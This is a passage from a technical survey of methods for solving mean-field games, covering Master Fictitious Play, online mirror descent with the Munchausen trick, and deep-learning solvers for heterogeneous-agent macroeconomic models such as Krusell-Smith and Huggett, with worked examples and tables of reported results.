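Some of the test distributions were Gaussians of various widths, with centres between those of the training crowds. The researchers made the others by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each cell and dividing each number by the total.

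No other population-dependent method was available for comparison, so the baselines all ignore the mean field:

- **Specialised policies.** Each is an equilibrium policy for one start, computed by ordinary fictitious play with exact best responses. It serves as the reference solution for its own start and shows how well a one-start policy transfers to the others.
- **A mixture-reward policy.** This is the best policy for an agent whose reward at each time is the average over the equilibrium flows from all the training starts.
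- **An unconditioned policy.** This comes from the same algorithm and network, with zeros in place of the population input.
- **A random policy.**

Perrin and colleagues measure exploitability and the Wasserstein distance between the flow that a policy produces and the equilibrium flow. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The results are shown as colour-coded grids on a logarithmic scale, which make it easier to rank the policies than to estimate how much they differ. In the first game, the master policy still performed well on the test distributions. In the second, Perrin and colleagues report that it outperformed the specialised, mixture-reward, unconditioned and random policies. The specialised policies have zero exploitability by construction on their own starting distributions, so the comparison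 with them concerns other starting distributions.

The unconditioned policy is the most informative baseline because it differs from the master policy only in its inputs. The mixture-reward policy can be a poor state-only policy because it is computed as if the population were fixed. In the coin-toss example, where 90% of the population starts at L or 90% at R, the equilibrium shares at L are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The averaged charge is therefore 0.5 at both locations, and the best policy for the averaged reward is to never move. If everyone adopts this policy, the exploitability is 0.54, compared with about 0.045 for the state-only equilibrium.

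The random test distributions are also easier than they look. In the row of 32 cells, such a crowd is already fairly even. People would have to move only about one cell each, on average, to make it uniform, compared with eight for a crowd packed into the middle cell. A policy that steps at random mixes neighbouring cells, which smooths out small bumps without using any information about where they are. Perrin and colleagues found that the random policy did well on these starts, as did specialised policies computed for other random starts. They attribute this to the game, where any policy with enough entropy, or randomness in its actions, performs well. Results on the Gaussian starts are therefore better evidence that the master policy uses its population input.

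### What each round costs

Every round of fictitious play requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem to find a best response to an average that has changed slightly since the previous round.

The average also moves more and more slowly. Round 10 can change it by a tenth, but round 1,000 only by a thousandth. Poor early rounds continue to affect it, since the first flow still has a weight of 1% after 100 rounds. *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* instead gives the newest flow a weight of 2/(k + 2), counting rounds from k = 0, which reduces the first flow's weight to about 0.02% after 100 rounds.

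The output is awkward to use as well. To run the mixture, each agent draws one of the K policies at the start and keeps it. This divides the population into K groups, all of which read the overall mean field μ̄ₙ but respond to it in their own ways. If μₖ,ₙ(x) is the share of group k in state x at time n, the whole population behaves as if everyone used

π̄ₙ(a | x) = Σₖ μₖ,ₙ(x) π̃ₖ(a | x, μ̄ₙ) / Σₖ μₖ,ₙ(x).

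The combined policy must weight each policy in a cell by the share of agents there who follow it. Suppose half the agents on a line always step left and the other half always step right. After a while, everyone near the left end belongs to the first group, so the combined policy there is to step left. Equal weights in every cell would instead make agents step left or right at random. Averaging the parameters of the K networks doesn't work either, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters.

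Since the groups' positions depend on how the game began and how long it has lasted, the combined rule depends on μ₀ and n as well as on x and the current mean field. It is therefore not a policy of the form π̃(a | x, μ), although each of its K components is. Wu, Laurière and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games by Deep Reinforcement Learning* that measuring exploitability during training means running all the past policies, so each measurement takes more computation than the last.

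### Distilling the mixture into one network

Grégoire Lambrecht and Mathieu Laurière used distillation to obtain a single expert policy for the beach bar and night clubs experiments in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*. Distillation means training one network to reproduce the behaviour of many.

Lambrecht and Laurière first extend fictitious play to common noise, for games with a finite horizon and one known initial distribution. For each sequence of shocks, they compute the mean-field flow that each past policy would produce and average these flows. The next policy is a best response to the average flows, with the reward averaged over shock sequences. It depends on the current mean field, whereas the policies in the 2020 paper by Perrin and colleagues depend on the whole history of shocks. Lambrecht and Laurière know the model, so they don't need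 Q-learning. They calculate the expected total reward directly and adjust the network's weights to increase it.

Distillation then repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of shock sequences and compute the average flow of the past policies under each.
2. Let the whole population use the single network under the same shocks.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the total absolute difference between the two flows.

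In the beach bar game, each best response took 1,000 training steps and distillation took 10,000. Distillation took 20,000 steps in the night clubs game. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, but each training step for a best response needed the flows of all the earlier policies. Over the 40 rounds of fictitious play, this required 820,000 batches of simulated flows, each with 500 shock sequences. Exploitability fell over the rounds in both games.

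A close match between the flows doesn't guarantee that the distilled policy is close to equilibrium, because the loss doesn't include actions. Suppose the beach bar population is evenly spread around its circle and no shock occurs. If everyone takes one step clockwise, the distribution is the same as if everyone had stayed, but each agent incurs the penalty for moving. The polynomial bound on exploitability in the same paper doesn't rule this out, since it requires the joint distributions over states and actions to be close. One could add the actions to the loss, or measure the distilled policy's exploitability separately. Applying distillation to Master Fictitious Play would also require matching the flows from every initial distribution used in training.

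*Learning controls in mean field games* proves that, without common noise, the policies in fictitious play converge in a strong sense for the continuous-space potential games it studies, under mild additional regularity assumptions. With common noise, it proves only a weaker form of convergence, which it attributes mainly to a loss of compactness. Roughly, a bounded sequence of policies that respond to random shocks may have no convergent subsequence.

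### Later comparisons

The original experiments established that the method could work, and later studies have used it as a baseline. Wu and colleagues ran Master Fictitious Play on four finite-horizon games, together with a version of fictitious play that doesn't take the population as an input. They trained on five starts and measured exploitability on other starts after 200 rounds:

| Game | Without the population input | Master Fictitious Play |
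|---|---|---|
| Spreading out in one room | 135.32 | 84.76 |
| Spreading out in four connected rooms | 146.45 | 72.66 |
| Beach bar | 83.24 | 40.12 |
| Linear-quadratic | 0 | 22.78 |

Exploitability scales with the rewards, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The population input reduced exploitability by between 37% and 52% in the first three games. In the linear-quadratic game, agents want to be near the population mean, and the penalty for moving is small compared with the reward for being there. Wu and colleagues suggest that a state-only policy can therefore send everyone to the same fixed position, wherever they start. The population input then has no benefit, and the network can still respond to it wrongly.

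In the same study, online mirror descent reached lower exploitability than Master Fictitious Play in all four games. It only evaluates the current policy in each round instead of finding a best response.

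## Learning over a finite horizon with online mirror descent

Like fictitious play, online mirror descent uses past iterations to dampen the feedback between policy and population, but it accumulates action values instead of averaging populations. Nemirovsky and Yudin introduced mirror descent as an optimisation method, and Saeed Hadikhanloo brought its online form to mean-field games in 2017. In *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021), Perolat, Perrin and colleagues developed a version for finite states and discrete time. Wu and colleagues extended it to population-dependent policies over a finite horizon and called the result Master Online Mirror Descent.

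### Evaluate, add and take a softmax

For a state-only policy and one starting distribution, iteration k has four steps:

1. Run the current policy πᵏ forward to get the population flow.
2. Work backward from the final time to compute Qᵏ, the Q-function of πᵏ against that flow.
3. Add it to the running sum, Sᵏ = Q⁰ + Q¹ + … + Qᵏ.
4. Set the new policy to πᵏ⁺¹(a | x) = exp(Sᵏ(x, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Sᵏ(x, b)/τ) at each time step.

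The formula in step 4, called a softmax, gives every action some probability and favours those with high totals. The temperature τ controls how far one iteration can move the policy. Step 2 averages over the actions that πᵏ would take next, whereas a best response would require the maximum over actions.

In the one-round two-location game with 90% of the population at L and τ = 0.5, half the population ends at L if everyone first switches with probability 1/2. Staying at L then gives −0.5 and leaving gives −0.7, so the probability of leaving L falls to 0.401. Over the next three iterations it falls to 0.381, 0.364 and 0.351, approaching the equilibrium value of 1/3. Agents at R also switch less often with each iteration. In fictitious play only the mixture of policies approached equilibrium, but here the latest policy does, so there is no need to keep the earlier ones.

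The temperature τ affects whether the policy converges. Near the equilibrium of this game, each iteration multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − 0.4/τ. That factor is 0.2 for τ = 0.5 but −3 for τ = 0.1, so at the lower temperature the policy overshoots and never settles. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten.

Guo and Laurière show the same sensitivity in a 15×15 concert room, using exact calculations and state-only policies. Their step size corresponds to 1/τ. With a congestion coefficient of 1 and no movement noise, a step size of 0.1 reached an exploitability of about 0.0077 after 1,000 updates, the lowest of the eight configurations they tried. When they raised the coefficient to 10, the same step size left the policy highly exploitable, while a step size of 0.01 reduced exploitability to about 0.66. With movement noise and the higher coefficient,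 fictitious play did better than either step size.

With a suitable step size, the method can be fast on very large problems. Perolat and colleagues simulated the evacuation of a 20-storey building with 40,000 cells per floor over 10,000 time steps, which makes eight billion combinations of position and time. Online mirror descent converged faster than fictitious play and needed half the memory.

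### Replacing the sum with a logarithm

A table can store the running sum of Q-functions for a state-only policy. Once the mean field is an input, each Q-function is a neural network, and adding the weights of two networks does not add their outputs. Summing the outputs directly would require keeping every network, and after 200 iterations each decision would require evaluating 200 of them.

This is unnecessary because the current policy already contains the sum. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

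τ ln πᵏ(a | x, μ) = Sᵏ⁻¹(x, μ, a) − τ ln Z(x, μ),

where Z is the denominator in the softmax. Now define

Q̃ᵏ(x, μ, a) = Qᵏ(x, μ, a) + τ ln πᵏ(a | x, μ).

This equals Sᵏ(x, μ, a) − τ ln Z(x, μ). The last term is the same for every action, so it cancels in the next softmax. Q̃ᵏ therefore produces the same policy as the full sum, and an algorithm needs only the newest Q-function and the previous policy. This is known as the Munchausen trick and comes from single-agent reinforcement learning.

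The first two iterations of the location game provide a check. These are the values for agents at L, rounded to three decimals:

| Quantity | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Q⁰ | −0.500 | −0.700 |
| Q¹ | −0.579 | −0.621 |
| Q⁰ + Q¹ | −1.079 | −1.321 |
| τ ln π¹ | −0.257 | −0.457 |
| Q̃¹ = Q¹ + τ ln π¹ | −0.835 | −1.078 |

The sum and Q̃¹ are both about 0.24 higher for staying than for leaving, and both give a probability of leaving of 0.381. Without the logarithm, Q¹ alone would be only 0.042 higher for staying, and the probability of leaving would rise back to 0.479.

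Wu and colleagues prove the equivalence in a way that also explains the damping. The new policy maximises

Σₐ π(a) Qᵏ(a) − τ KL(π ‖ πᵏ),

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q. The first term rewards good actions and the second penalises departures from the previous policy. The strength of the penalty stays the same throughout training, whereas the steps in fictitious play shrink as 1/k.

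### Master Online Mirror Descent

The full algorithm trains one network that takes the time step n, the agent's state x, the mean field μ and the action. In the exploration experiments, it has two hidden layers of 64 units. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Simulate 500 agents who use the current policy from each training start. This gives one population flow per start.
2. Empty the replay buffer, the memory that stores steps of play.
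3. Let a single agent play against each of these flows in turn, store every step in the buffer, and train the network on random batches from it.
4. Take the softmax of the network's output as the new policy.

Suppose an agent in situation s = (n, x, μ) takes action a, receives r and reaches s' = (n + 1, x', μ'). Training moves Q̃(s, a) towards the target

r + τ ln π_old(a | s) + γ Σₐ′ π_new(a' | s') [ Q̃(s', a') − τ ln π_old(a' | s') ].

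The network learns Q̃ rather than Q, so the target subtracts the logarithm at the next step to recover Q there. The logarithm outside the sum then adds information from earlier iterations. To keep the logarithm finite when a probability approaches zero, Wu and colleagues clip it using a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

π_old is the policy from the previous iteration, and π_new is the one that the network is currently learning. Ordinary policy evaluation would use π_old in both places. According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier deep-learning version for state-only policies did so, and their change makes training more stable. The logarithmic identity still works, because it holds for any Q-function. But the sum now contains the values of each new policy against the flow of the old one, which is a slightly different algorithm from the one above.

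Two details matter when reimplementing the method. The Bellman equation printed in the 2024 paper takes a maximum over the next action, which would compute a best response, but the training target averages over it, as policy evaluation requires. The exploration experiments train with γ = 0.99, although the game's total reward is undiscounted, so a reward 30 steps ahead counts for about 26% less in training than in the definition of exploitability.

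#### A buffer that mixes starts

Each random batch can contain steps from every training start, which guards against catastrophic forgetting. In the four-room game, Wu and colleagues found that a network trained with a small buffer forgot some starts and performed poorly.

Emptying the buffer at each iteration also removes steps whose next mean field came from an outdated policy. This loses little information, because the previous policy already encodes the accumulated values.

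#### Why the network needs the time

In the two-round location game with 58% of the population at L, some agents leave if two rounds remain, but nobody moves if only one remains. A network without time as an input would produce the same output in both cases. The discounted version has no final round, so its master policy doesn't need time as an input.

Wu and colleagues give the network the time as a one-hot vector, a list with a one at the current step and zeros elsewhere. They argue that a single number would suggest meaningful values between consecutive steps. A one-hot vector also makes it easy for the network to change its behaviour abruptly. In one test on 11 cells in a line, the beach bar closes at time 20 and the crowd then spreads out evenly again.

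### Results on unfamiliar starts

The exploitability figures for fictitious play in the previous section come from Wu and colleagues' comparison of five algorithms on the same four games. Each game lasts 30 steps in the reported settings. Two are exploration games, where agents try to spread out. These and the beach bar game use 11×11 maps, while the linear-quadratic game takes place on a line.

Master Online Mirror Descent had four competitors: fictitious play with and without the mean field as an input, the earlier state-only version of deep online mirror descent, and the new algorithm with the mean field removed. All five trained on five starts. The table gives their exploitability on separate test starts after 200 iterations:

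| Algorithm | One room | Four rooms | Beach bar | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play, state-only | 135.32 | 146.45 | 83.24 | 0 |
| Master Fictitious Play | 84.76 | 72.66 | 40.12 | 22.78 |
| Earlier mirror descent, state-only | 175.91 | 166.84 | 80.81 | 0 |
| New mirror descent, state-only | 163.42 | 159.67 | 61.71 | 0 |
| Master Online Mirror Descent | 78.2 | 60.0 | 22.05 | 8.20 |

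The last two rows isolate the effect of the population input. Adding it cut exploitability by 52% in one room, 62% in four rooms and 64% in the beach bar game. The beach bar result is surprising, since Wu and colleagues expected the initial distribution to matter little when everyone heads for the same bar.

The choice of algorithm mattered less in the exploration games than in the beach bar game. Master Online Mirror Descent had 8% lower exploitability than Master Fictitious Play in one room and 17% lower in four rooms, compared with 45% lower in the beach bar game. The table gives no spread across runs, so the 8% difference is weak evidence by itself. Without the population input, fictitious play beat both versions of mirror descent in the exploration games.

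None of these policies is close to equilibrium on the test starts. In the open room, a perfectly even crowd would earn log 121, or about 4.8, per step before movement costs. An exploitability of 78.2 means a deviator could gain roughly 2.5 per step. All the algorithms did better on their training starts, and Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting and too little training data.

They also trained on 30 initial distributions in the exploration games: ten with everyone in one cell, ten Gaussian and ten random. The network with two layers of 64 units struggled to converge, so they used layers of 256. For this test, they computed the deviator's best response by dynamic programming instead of training a network, since a response that fell short of the best one would make exploitability look too low. Master Online Mirror Descent again had lower exploitability than Master Fictitious Play.

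In theory, evaluating a policy takes less work than finding a best response. In these experiments, however, both methods trained a similar network for up to 30,000 steps per iteration, and the learning phase took slightly longer with mirror descent. Mirror descent's savings came from converging faster and keeping one network instead of all the past ones.

### Why state-only policies won the linear-quadratic game

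The state-only methods all scored zero in the linear-quadratic game, while Master Online Mirror Descent scored 8.20. The same algorithm without the population input also scored zero, so slow updating doesn't explain the difference. Apparently, the equilibrium policy did not need that input for the initial distributions used in testing, but the master networks had learned policies that depended on it.

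Wu and colleagues suggest a fixed meeting point for every start as the explanation. This would not be an equilibrium in the continuous model, where the population mean stays put without common noise. But agents on this line move by whole cells, which changes the incentives. If the whole crowd is in one cell and moves one cell to the right, each agent incurs a movement penalty of 0.5, ignoring individual noise and a very small term in the reward. An agent who waits one step and then catches up incurs the same penalty plus 0.25 for being away from the mean. She is therefore better off moving with the others, even though the crowd had no reason to move. A crowd that walks slowly to a fixed meeting point can therefore be in equilibrium.

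A simpler possible explanation is that all the starts have the same mean m₀. In that case, the known formula for this model gives the same time-dependent, state-only policy for each of them, because an agent's best action depends only on the time and her distance from the mean. The time index would then be enough, even if the starts differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues illustrate the training and test starts for the exploration and beach bar games but not for this one, so their results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

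Testing the policies from crowds centred near opposite ends of the line would help, because if the state-only policies still scored zero, a common mean could not be the reason. The zeros may also be rounded values, since a softmax policy always keeps some probability on inferior actions.

### Adding common noise

In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues allow a shock ξₙ to affect everyone's rewards and transitions at time n. The policy becomes πₙ(a | x, μ, Ξₙ), where Ξₙ = (ξ₀, …, ξₙ) is the record of shocks so far. They generate the full sequence in advance but reveal it one step at a time. Zeros replace the future shocks, which keeps the network's input at a fixed length.

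The whole record is often more than an agent needs. In their model, the reward and the transition at time n depend on ξₙ but not on earlier shocks. Suppose also that the probabilities for ξₙ₊₁ depend only on ξₙ and the time. Then (n, x, μ, ξₙ) is enough, as one can see by working backward:

- At the final time, the reward depends only on x, μ, the action and the current shock.
- If the value at time n + 1 depends only on x, μ and ξₙ₊₁, then everything that affects the choice at time n depends only on x, μ and ξₙ.

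This assumes that the equilibrium is unique or that agents select one with a rule based on the same inputs. Otherwise, agents could use an old shock to coordinate on an equilibrium, even if the shock no longer affects rewards or transitions.

In the beach bar experiment with common noise, the bar may close at random halfway through the game. The network can use the bar's current status and the time in place of the full history of the noise. But to predict when a storm that usually lasts two days will end, an agent must also know when it began. Adding the storm's age to the current shock provides this information without storing the whole history.

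If the population's initial distribution is known, the record of shocks and the policy together determine the current mean field, so the network receives the same information twice. Perolat and colleagues use this fact to handle common noise with state-only policies, by making the record part of the agent's state. In their example, a crowd follows a point of interest that moves five times, each time in one of four directions chosen at random. The resulting table covers 273 billion states and takes up five terabytes. If the initial distribution is unknown, the record no longer determines the mean field, and the policy needs both as inputs.

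The linear-quadratic experiment with common noise uses two preset shock sequences. In one, the shock is 10 up to time 8, zero up to time 20 and −10 afterwards, while the other begins with −10. During the quiet period, only the earlier shocks identify the sequence. If these are the only possible sequences, the first shock determines all the later ones, which makes this a mild test of common noise. Wu and colleagues report that all the fictitious play and mirror descent methods converged at the same rate in this game, so the experiment provides no evidence that the population input helps.

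### What remains unproved

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version with exact Q-functions, in which a continuous time t replaces the iteration number. Transitions must not depend on the population, and the game must satisfy a strict form of monotonicity. Let π* be the equilibrium policy and μ* its flow. With the softmax, the proof measures the distance between the current policy π and equilibrium by

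H = Σₙ Σₓ μ*ₙ(x) KL(π*ₙ(· | x) ‖ πₙ(· | x)).

Leaving out μ₀ from the notation, write J(π; μ) for one agent's reward and μ^π for the flow that π produces. Then

dH/dt = [ J(π; μ*) − J(π*; μ*) ] + [ J(π; μ^π) + J(π*; μ*) − J(π; μ*) − J(π*; μ^π) ].

The first bracket is at most zero because π* is a best response to its own flow. Monotonicity makes the second bracket negative whenever the two flows differ. H therefore decreases, and the policy converges to equilibrium, but the proof gives no rate. The corresponding result for fictitious play gives a rate of 1/t. Guo and Laurière note that the actual algorithm, with its separate iterations, needs its own analysis, including conditions on the step size. This is because separate iterations can overshoot, as they do in the location game.

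The theorem covers a single initial distribution and policies that do not depend on the population distribution. Applying it separately to each initial distribution does not cover Master Online Mirror Descent, because that algorithm sums different Q-values. Suppose the population in the two-round location game reaches its second move with 50% at L in one iteration and 58% in the next. Ordinary mirror descent adds the first iteration's Q-values at 50% to the second's at 58%. The master version evaluates its policy at 58%, so it adds both iterations' Q-values for that distribution. The population never reached 58% in the earlier iteration, so the network had to extrapolate. Even with exact Q-functions, the two algorithms would produce different sequences of policies.

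Neural networks add a further problem because any error in Q̃ᵏ enters the next policy and, through the logarithm of that policy, every later total. Random errors may partly cancel, but a systematic bias builds up along with the correct values.

Wu and colleagues leave a convergence proof to future work in both versions, though the 2025 paper sketches how monotonicity would have to hold under each shock. Proofs can require assumptions that standard test games violate, even for methods that do not use neural networks. *Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (2026) analyses a related method under monotonicity and assumes that costs are Lipschitz in the population distribution. The exploration games do not meet the Lipschitz condition, because the slope of −log μ(x) grows without limit as a cell empties.

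## Computing policies when shocks hit the whole population

In macroeconomic models, a change in productivity affects every household's income at once. The distribution of wealth then moves at random, so households cannot work it out from the date alone. Moll and Ryzhik (2025), in *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, explain that this common noise makes it necessary to solve the master equation if agents have rational expectations, meaning that they correctly know all the relevant transition probabilities. Economists were already looking for ways to avoid solving this equation in the 1990s, before it had its present name.

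### The Krusell-Smith model

The standard test case is a model that Per Krusell and Anthony Smith published in 1998. It has a large population of households with an infinite horizon, and each household's state is its wealth a and whether it has a job. In each period, a household chooses how much to consume, c, and carries the rest forward, but it cannot borrow. *DeepHAM* (Han, Yang and E, 2021) solves a version in which the household's reward is ln c. Job losses hit households individually, while productivity Z switches at random between a high and a low value for the whole economy.

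Firms rent the households' wealth as capital. If K is average wealth and L is the labour supply, competition between firms gives the prices

r = αZ(K/L)^(α−1),  w = (1 − α)Z(K/L)^α,

where r is the rent on capital and w is the wage. A household's wealth in the next period is (1 + r − δ)a plus its wages or unemployment benefit, minus c, where δ is the rate at which capital wears out.

With α = 0.36, δ = 0.08 and Z = L = 1, raising average wealth from 5 to 6 lowers the net return on saving from 4.9% to 3.4% and raises the wage by 7%. Saving becomes less attractive when others save more, just as a location does when it fills up. But prices also affect how a household's wealth evolves, so the uniqueness and convergence proofs that require population-independent transitions do not apply.

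Average wealth determines today's prices. To decide how much to save, a household also needs to predict future prices, and therefore future average wealth. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, notes that today's average is generally not enough to predict future averages, because they also depend on who holds the wealth now.

Suppose a household with wealth a carries forward 0.95a − 0.5, or nothing if that is negative. If every household has 10, average wealth in the next period is 9. If half the households have nothing and the other half have 20, the average today is still 10, but the next period's average is 9.25.

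### Forecasting from average wealth

Krusell and Smith let households ignore the difference. Their method works as follows:

1. Guess a forecasting rule, usually ln K' = b_Z + c_Z ln K, with one pair of coefficients for each value of Z.
2. Solve the household's Bellman equation with its own wealth, its employment status, Z and K as the state.
3. Simulate a large population that uses the resulting policy, and fit the forecasting rule to the simulated path of K.
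4. Repeat with the new coefficients until they stop changing.

The resulting population-dependent policy uses only one number from the distribution. In the example above, the forecast would be exact if every household had at least 0.53, because they would then all save by the same linear rule. The shortcut works well when the households that don't follow such a rule, mainly the poorest, hold little of the total wealth.

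That appears to be the case in the original model. Han and colleagues measured the Bellman error, which indicates how far a solution is from satisfying the household's Bellman equation. It was 0.0253 for Maliar and colleagues' implementation of the Krusell-Smith method. Han and colleagues consider this small, and their more accurate solution produced very similar paths for the economy.

The method becomes impractical when the economy has several kinds of shock or households hold several kinds of asset. Each extra variable, and each extra moment needed to forecast it, adds a dimension to the grid on which the method solves the Bellman equation.

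It also works poorly when prices have no formula. In a model by Mark Huggett, households lend to one another, and the interest rate has to adjust until total lending equals total borrowing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics*, recount that the organisers of a comparison of solution methods, published in 2010, originally asked every team to solve this model with common shocks. The organisers dropped the model from the project because no team could solve it.

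### Letting a network choose the summary

DeepHAM replaces average wealth with a learned summary. As in DeepSets, a small network φ assigns a number to each household's wealth, and the policy takes the average of φ over the population as an input. Han and colleagues call this average a generalised moment.

The method represents the population by 50 households, a number that Han and colleagues found large enough for this model. Each round has three steps:

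1. Simulate the economy under the current policy until it settles into its long-run random pattern, and store samples of the population.
2. Train a value network to predict the discounted reward that households collect from those samples onward.
3. Improve the policy by simulating T periods and adding the value network's estimate for everything after that. One household's policy changes while the others keep the previous one, and then everyone adopts the new policy.

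The value network in step 3 lets the method handle an infinite horizon with short simulations. Since the samples come from the economy's long-run behaviour, the method has little data on populations the economy rarely reaches.

Han and colleagues compared Bellman errors between methods, both in the Krusell-Smith model and in a larger model with a financial sector. For the larger model, the comparison method used a more flexible, nonlinear forecasting rule.

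| Method | Krusell-Smith model | Model with a financial sector |
|---|---|---|
| Krusell-Smith method | 0.0253 | 0.00417 |
| DeepHAM with average wealth | 0.0184 | 0.00405 |
| DeepHAM with one learned moment | 0.0151 | 0.00422 |

In the first model, DeepHAM reduced the error by 40%. It achieved about two thirds of that improvement using only average wealth, the same summary of the distribution that the older method uses. In the second model, the differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. DeepHAM's advantage there is its running time, which was only 12% longer than for the simpler model.

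The learned moment captures an effect of redistribution that average wealth misses. In the Krusell-Smith model, φ rises faster at low wealth than at high wealth, so moving money from the richest households to the poorest raises the moment. The value network predicts that this makes households in the middle slightly worse off, even though they aren't part of the transfer. With fewer households at the borrowing limit, the population saves more, which lowers the return on capital and raises wages. This hurts the middle households because, in this calibration, they earn more from capital than from work. Under the Krusell-Smith method, the transfer has no immediate effect on them, because average wealth is unchanged.

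DeepHAM needs an explicit formula for prices, so it does not solve the Huggett model either.

### Solving the master equation directly

Gu, Laurière and colleagues (2024), in *Global Solutions to Master Equations for Continuous Time Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomic Models*, keep the master equation but replace its distribution with a finite-dimensional approximation. They consider three approximations: a finite number of agents, a grid of individual states, or the distribution's coefficients on a fixed set of functions. They then train a neural network to satisfy the resulting equation, much as the deep Galerkin method does for finite-state games. Because their models have an infinite horizon, a small residual alone may not identify the right solution, as in the discounted bank model.

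Bilal (2023), in *Solving Heterogeneous Agent Models with the Master Equation*, instead approximates the value function near a steady state, the distribution at which the economy would stay if there were no common shocks. Let μ̄ be that distribution and h a small departure from it. To first order,

V(x, μ̄ + h) ≈ V(x, μ̄) + Σ_y D(x, y) h(y),

where D(x, y) is the effect on an agent in state x of having slightly more people in state y. D depends on two individual states instead of an individual state and a whole distribution. With 1,000 states, it is a table of a million numbers, which a computer can store easily. Bilal shows that the first-order master equation reduces to a standard Bellman equation for these derivatives. A second-order version adds the curvature needed to study risk.

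The continuous-time two-location game shows how the error grows. With no discounting and a long time left, its master equation has the exact solution

w(m) = (m − 1/2) √(2/m)

for m of at least 1/2, where w is the advantage of being at R and m is the share of the population at L. Near the steady state of m = 1/2, the first-order approximation is 2(m − 1/2), and the second-order one also subtracts 2(m − 1/2)².

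| Share at L | Exact advantage of R | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| 0.9 | 0.596 | 0.800 | 0.480 |

At 0.6, the second-order error is under 2%. At 0.9, neither approximation is accurate, and agents who used the first-order approximation would leave L about a third too fast.

Economic models show a similar pattern. In *State Reduction and Second-order Perturbations of Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Reiter (2023) found that second-order approximations were substantially more accurate than linear ones when common shocks were medium-sized or large. Bilal found that a model of migration between regions was nearly linear for shocks of conventional size, so a first-order solution may be enough there. Moll objects that local approximations can miss crises entirely. If large shocks occasionally move an economy between a normal state and a depressed one,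 an expansion around the normal state does not describe the depressed one.

### Exact individual transitions, sampled shocks

Wibault and colleagues divide methods for games with common noise according to what they calculate exactly:

- **Dynamic programming** uses the known probabilities for both individual transitions and common shocks, and averages over all of them.
- **Reinforcement learning** samples both. It usually estimates the mean field by simulating many agents.
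- **Hybrid methods** calculate the individual transitions exactly and sample only the common shocks.

Averaging over every sequence of common shocks is impractical in a long game, but averaging over individual risk is much easier. If each employed worker keeps her job with probability 0.9, the expected share who keep their jobs is exactly 0.9. An estimate from 100 simulated workers would typically be off by 0.03, which would add noise to every policy update.

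A hybrid method therefore draws a sequence of shocks and, at each step, multiplies the mean field by the matrix of individual transition probabilities. It uses the same matrix to calculate an agent's expected reward along that sequence. This requires a known model and few enough individual states. If each agent's state were a large portfolio, for example, the method would need sampling.

DeepHAM also uses known individual dynamics to improve the policy. Wibault and colleagues count it as an early hybrid method, although it simulates the individual shocks to its 50 households.

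### Structural Policy Gradient

Yang and colleagues take the hybrid approach further and remove the distribution from the policy's inputs. In their algorithm, Structural Policy Gradient, a household reads its own state, the common shock and current prices. These are few enough numbers that a table can hold the policy. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Simulate the economy many times under the current policy, with different common shocks. The full wealth distribution evolves in each simulation and determines the prices.
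2. For each simulated path of prices, calculate the exact expected reward of a household that follows the policy, averaged over individual starting states.
3. Change the entries of the table in the direction that raises this reward, treating the prices as fixed.

If dₜ is the probability distribution of one household's state at time t and u(c) is its reward from consuming c, the algorithm maximises

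(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ βᵗ Σₓ dₜ(x) u(cₜ(x))

over N simulated paths, where β is the discount factor. Both dₜ and cₜ depend on the path n. Changing the policy changes what the household consumes and how its own wealth evolves.

If step 3 did not treat prices as fixed, the algorithm would solve a planner's problem instead of finding an equilibrium. The two solutions can differ greatly. In a related model with common shocks, Han and colleagues found average wealth of 34.3 in equilibrium and 95.8 under a planner who maximised average welfare. The planner chooses more capital because it raises wages, which matter most to poor households.

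Using the current price as an input to the policy also makes the Huggett model manageable. The policy specifies how much each household would save at every interest rate, so adding up these amounts gives total saving as a function of the rate. If households would borrow a net 0.1 on average at 2% and save 0.3 on average at 3%, linear interpolation puts the market-clearing rate at 2.25%. The algorithm finds the market-clearing rate this way in every simulated period, even while the policy is still poor.

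On one graphics processor, the method took an average of 57 seconds to solve the Krusell-Smith model and 75 seconds to solve the Huggett model, over ten runs. A third model, in which firms must also set prices in advance of inflation, took 200 seconds. The policies varied little between runs except for very rich households, which rarely occur in the simulations.

The solution is an equilibrium only among policies with these limited inputs. Economists call it a restricted perceptions equilibrium. It is not a master policy, because a household that could also see the wealth distribution might do better. Yang and colleagues made two comparisons to see how much the restriction matters.

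First, they started the Krusell-Smith economy from the same distribution under their policy and under DeepHAM, and applied the same shocks. The paths of total consumption and capital were almost identical. This is a fairly easy test for a policy that reads prices. Dividing the wage equation by the one for r gives

K = L · αw / ((1 − α)r),

so a household's policy can infer average wealth from the two prices. It has the information that the Krusell-Smith method uses, in a model where that information is known to be nearly enough.

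The second comparison used the Huggett model, which has only one price, the interest rate. Letting households also observe the previous period's rate hardly changed their consumption. This suggests that the current rate is nearly enough there too, although a longer history might still help. Neither result shows that prices are enough in a model with financial crises, an application that Yang and colleagues call promising but have not yet tried.

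### Adding a memory of public signals

When current prices don't provide enough information, past prices may help. A price that has been falling for a year can carry different information from the same price after a year of increases. Wibault and colleagues therefore extended the method to policies that depend on the history of a public signal, and called the extension Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient.

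Memory normally makes exact calculation impossible, because agents in the same state could behave differently if each remembered her own past. The algorithm would then have to track the share of the population with every possible history. The recurrent method lets agents remember only what everyone has seen. A recurrent network compresses this shared history into one vector, which it updates once per period and all agents use. Agents in the same state still behave alike, so the ordinary mean field is enough to simulate the population.

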